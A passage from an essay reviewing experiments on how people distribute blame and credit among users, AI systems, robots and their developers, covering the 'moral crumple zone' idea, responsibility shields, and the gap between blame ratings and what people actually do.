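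In the first study, people blamed themselves more than the app. People whose app explained its classifications with pictures blamed it slightly less than people whose app didn't (3.7 versus 4.2 out of 7). Perhaps the pictures gave them a chance to spot the mistake, which made it harder to use the app as an excuse. But they didn't blame themselves significantly more, and the second study, which tested three kinds of explanation separately, found no reliable effect on blame for the app.

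In the second study, people blamed themselves (4.7) and the app (4.6) about equally, the developers somewhat less (4.3) and the poisoned friend least (3.7). How much they blamed the app was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves. If they had been using the app as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less. People who blamed the app more tended to blame its developers more, so for some of them, blaming the app may have been a way of blaming the people who made it.

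Participants could easily be honest because the mushroom poisoning was imaginary. A man who had really poisoned his friend would have a much stronger motive to say that the app told him to do it, and a few participants did give similar reasons.

### Blaming the nearest human

Machines can also bring blame on people who deserve little of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system and its makers. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

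The human assistant in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals could easily end up in this position. The assistant's "No" is on record, and it is much easier to understand than the company decisions that allowed the car to send such a question and act on the answer.

Some of the experimental results fit Elish's idea. In the story of the military raid, people blamed the operator almost as much as they blamed the officer who had ordered him to deploy the robot. In one study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, and a human obeyed an AI system's instruction to hack bank accounts. People rated the human's blame at 87 out of 100, compared with only 47 for an AI system that obeyed the same instruction from a human. They presumably thought the human could have refused.

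There is good reason to blame a person who could have refused, but an operator with only two seconds to overrule a machine may not have that choice. Participants who read a few sentences about an accident are unlikely to think of this limit unless the story mentions it.

Dawtry and Callan report that in studies of driverless cars, people blame the person in the driving seat less and the manufacturer more when the car is more autonomous. So people don't always blame whoever is closest. They seem to notice when a driver is no longer really driving, but may find this harder to notice when a system leaves a human nominally in charge.

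### Praise and credit

Researchers have studied praise much less than blame. Christoph Bartneck, Juliane Reichenbach and Julie Carpenter (2008), in *The Carrot and the Stick*, recorded how people praised and punished their partners in a cooperative game. In their first experiment, people treated a computer much as they treated a human. They gave more praise and less punishment to robots that looked very like humans or animals, although hardly anyone believed that a robot was really playing. In a second experiment, people praised AIBO, Sony's robot dog, more than a human partner but punished it just as much.

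Extra praise could mislead a robot that learns from it. If people thank a charming robot for mediocre work, it will get a high reward without improving. An engineer might need to correct for a robot's appearance before using people's praise to train it.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023) that people who use AI to produce something may deserve blame for harmful results more readily than credit for good ones. Credit usually depends on skill or effort, and a student who asks a chatbot for an essay has shown little of either. But if the essay contains a libel and she publishes it without checking, her lack of effort is part of what she did wrong.

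A later experiment by Earp and colleagues, with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, partly supports this. Participants generally gave users more credit for a good result if the AI system had been trained on the users' earlier writing, but this mostly did not change how much they blamed users for a harmful one.

The asymmetry may be fair to the student, but people who expect blame if AI goes wrong and no credit if it goes well have a reason to hide that they used it, as Toyota's workers hid their mistakes. If they hid it, their colleagues would be less likely to check the results.

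### A shield or a warning

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) mentions the fear that AI systems will become "responsibility shields", taking blame that should go to people, who then won't have to answer for what they did. A more hopeful view is that blame can show where a system has gone wrong, as the angry letters about toasters did.

Their own experiments, which involved 1,153 people in total, are relevant to both views. In one, 209 people read about an AI system that had rejected a job applicant named Taylor. People blamed the system's developer and the company using it more when the system explained that it had rejected her because she was a woman than when it cited her lack of experience or gave no reason. They did not blame the system itself significantly more.

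In another experiment, 406 people were given stories in which an AI system classed a patient, Taylor, as non-urgent even though she had symptoms of a heart attack. In half the stories, she died. Her death increased blame for the system, the developer and the hospital, most clearly for the hospital. From all their studies, Lima and colleagues concluded that unfairness mainly affected blame for developers, while harm mainly affected blame for users. Blame for the AI system depended mostly on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine.

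These results ease the worry that machines will shield people from blame, since people faced with an obvious injustice became angrier with the humans behind the system. But they also suggest that blame for the machine is a poor guide to what went wrong, because it reflects people's general opinions about machines more than the details of the case. Dawtry and Callan's results support this, since calling a machine an "autonomous robot" increased blame for it even though the accident was the same.

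The content of people's complaints is probably more useful than how much they blame the robot. In the second mushroom study, people usually justified their ratings by saying what someone should or could have done, such as that the developers should have checked the app or that they themselves could have asked an expert. An investigator could follow up each of these suggestions. A company that receives angry messages about its delivery robot should read them to learn what happened, not just count them. The woman with the broken wrist is probably right that the robot detected her and didn't slow down, even if she is wrong to call it callous.

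Blaming a robot can shield the people responsible, and this is more dangerous when a company encourages it. A spokesman who says that "the robot made an error" says nothing false, but he leaves out who chose the robot's priorities. The experiments give little reassurance about this, because participants were generally told which humans were responsible. After a real accident, people may not know about the developer who skipped the safety tests, and so can't blame them.

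### Ratings and conduct

All this evidence consists of what people say, mostly after reading a paragraph. Asking someone how much blame a robot deserves implies that the question makes sense. A person who finds it silly can choose the lowest number, but many will politely choose something higher. Several of these studies found average scores of around 3 out of 7 for robots, which could reflect mild blame or just a wish to be helpful.

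Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that such ratings may not match what people do. Lee's online and laboratory studies also produced different results, which is another reason for caution. She and her colleagues suggest that people online felt more anonymous, while those in the laboratory had just met the experimenters and may have been more careful about social norms. Someone a robot had actually injured might be much less restrained than either group. Lima and colleagues mention that after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, people attacked other self-driving cars.

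Blame ratings also don't measure what people do next. Forward-looking theorists need to know whether the person blaming complains to the company, stops using its robots or supports a stricter law, and whether the company then changes anything. A woman might rate a robot and the company that made it 6 out of 7 each for blame, shout at the robot, feel better and never write to the company. Her ratings alone would suggest that the robot had not shielded the company at all.

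Researchers could test this by adapting Kahn's experiment. A robot would wrongly deny people a prize, and half of them would have a chance to scold it. Everyone would then get the address of the company that made it. If fewer people in the half that could scold the robot complained to the company, blaming robots would have a drawback that none of these studies has measured.
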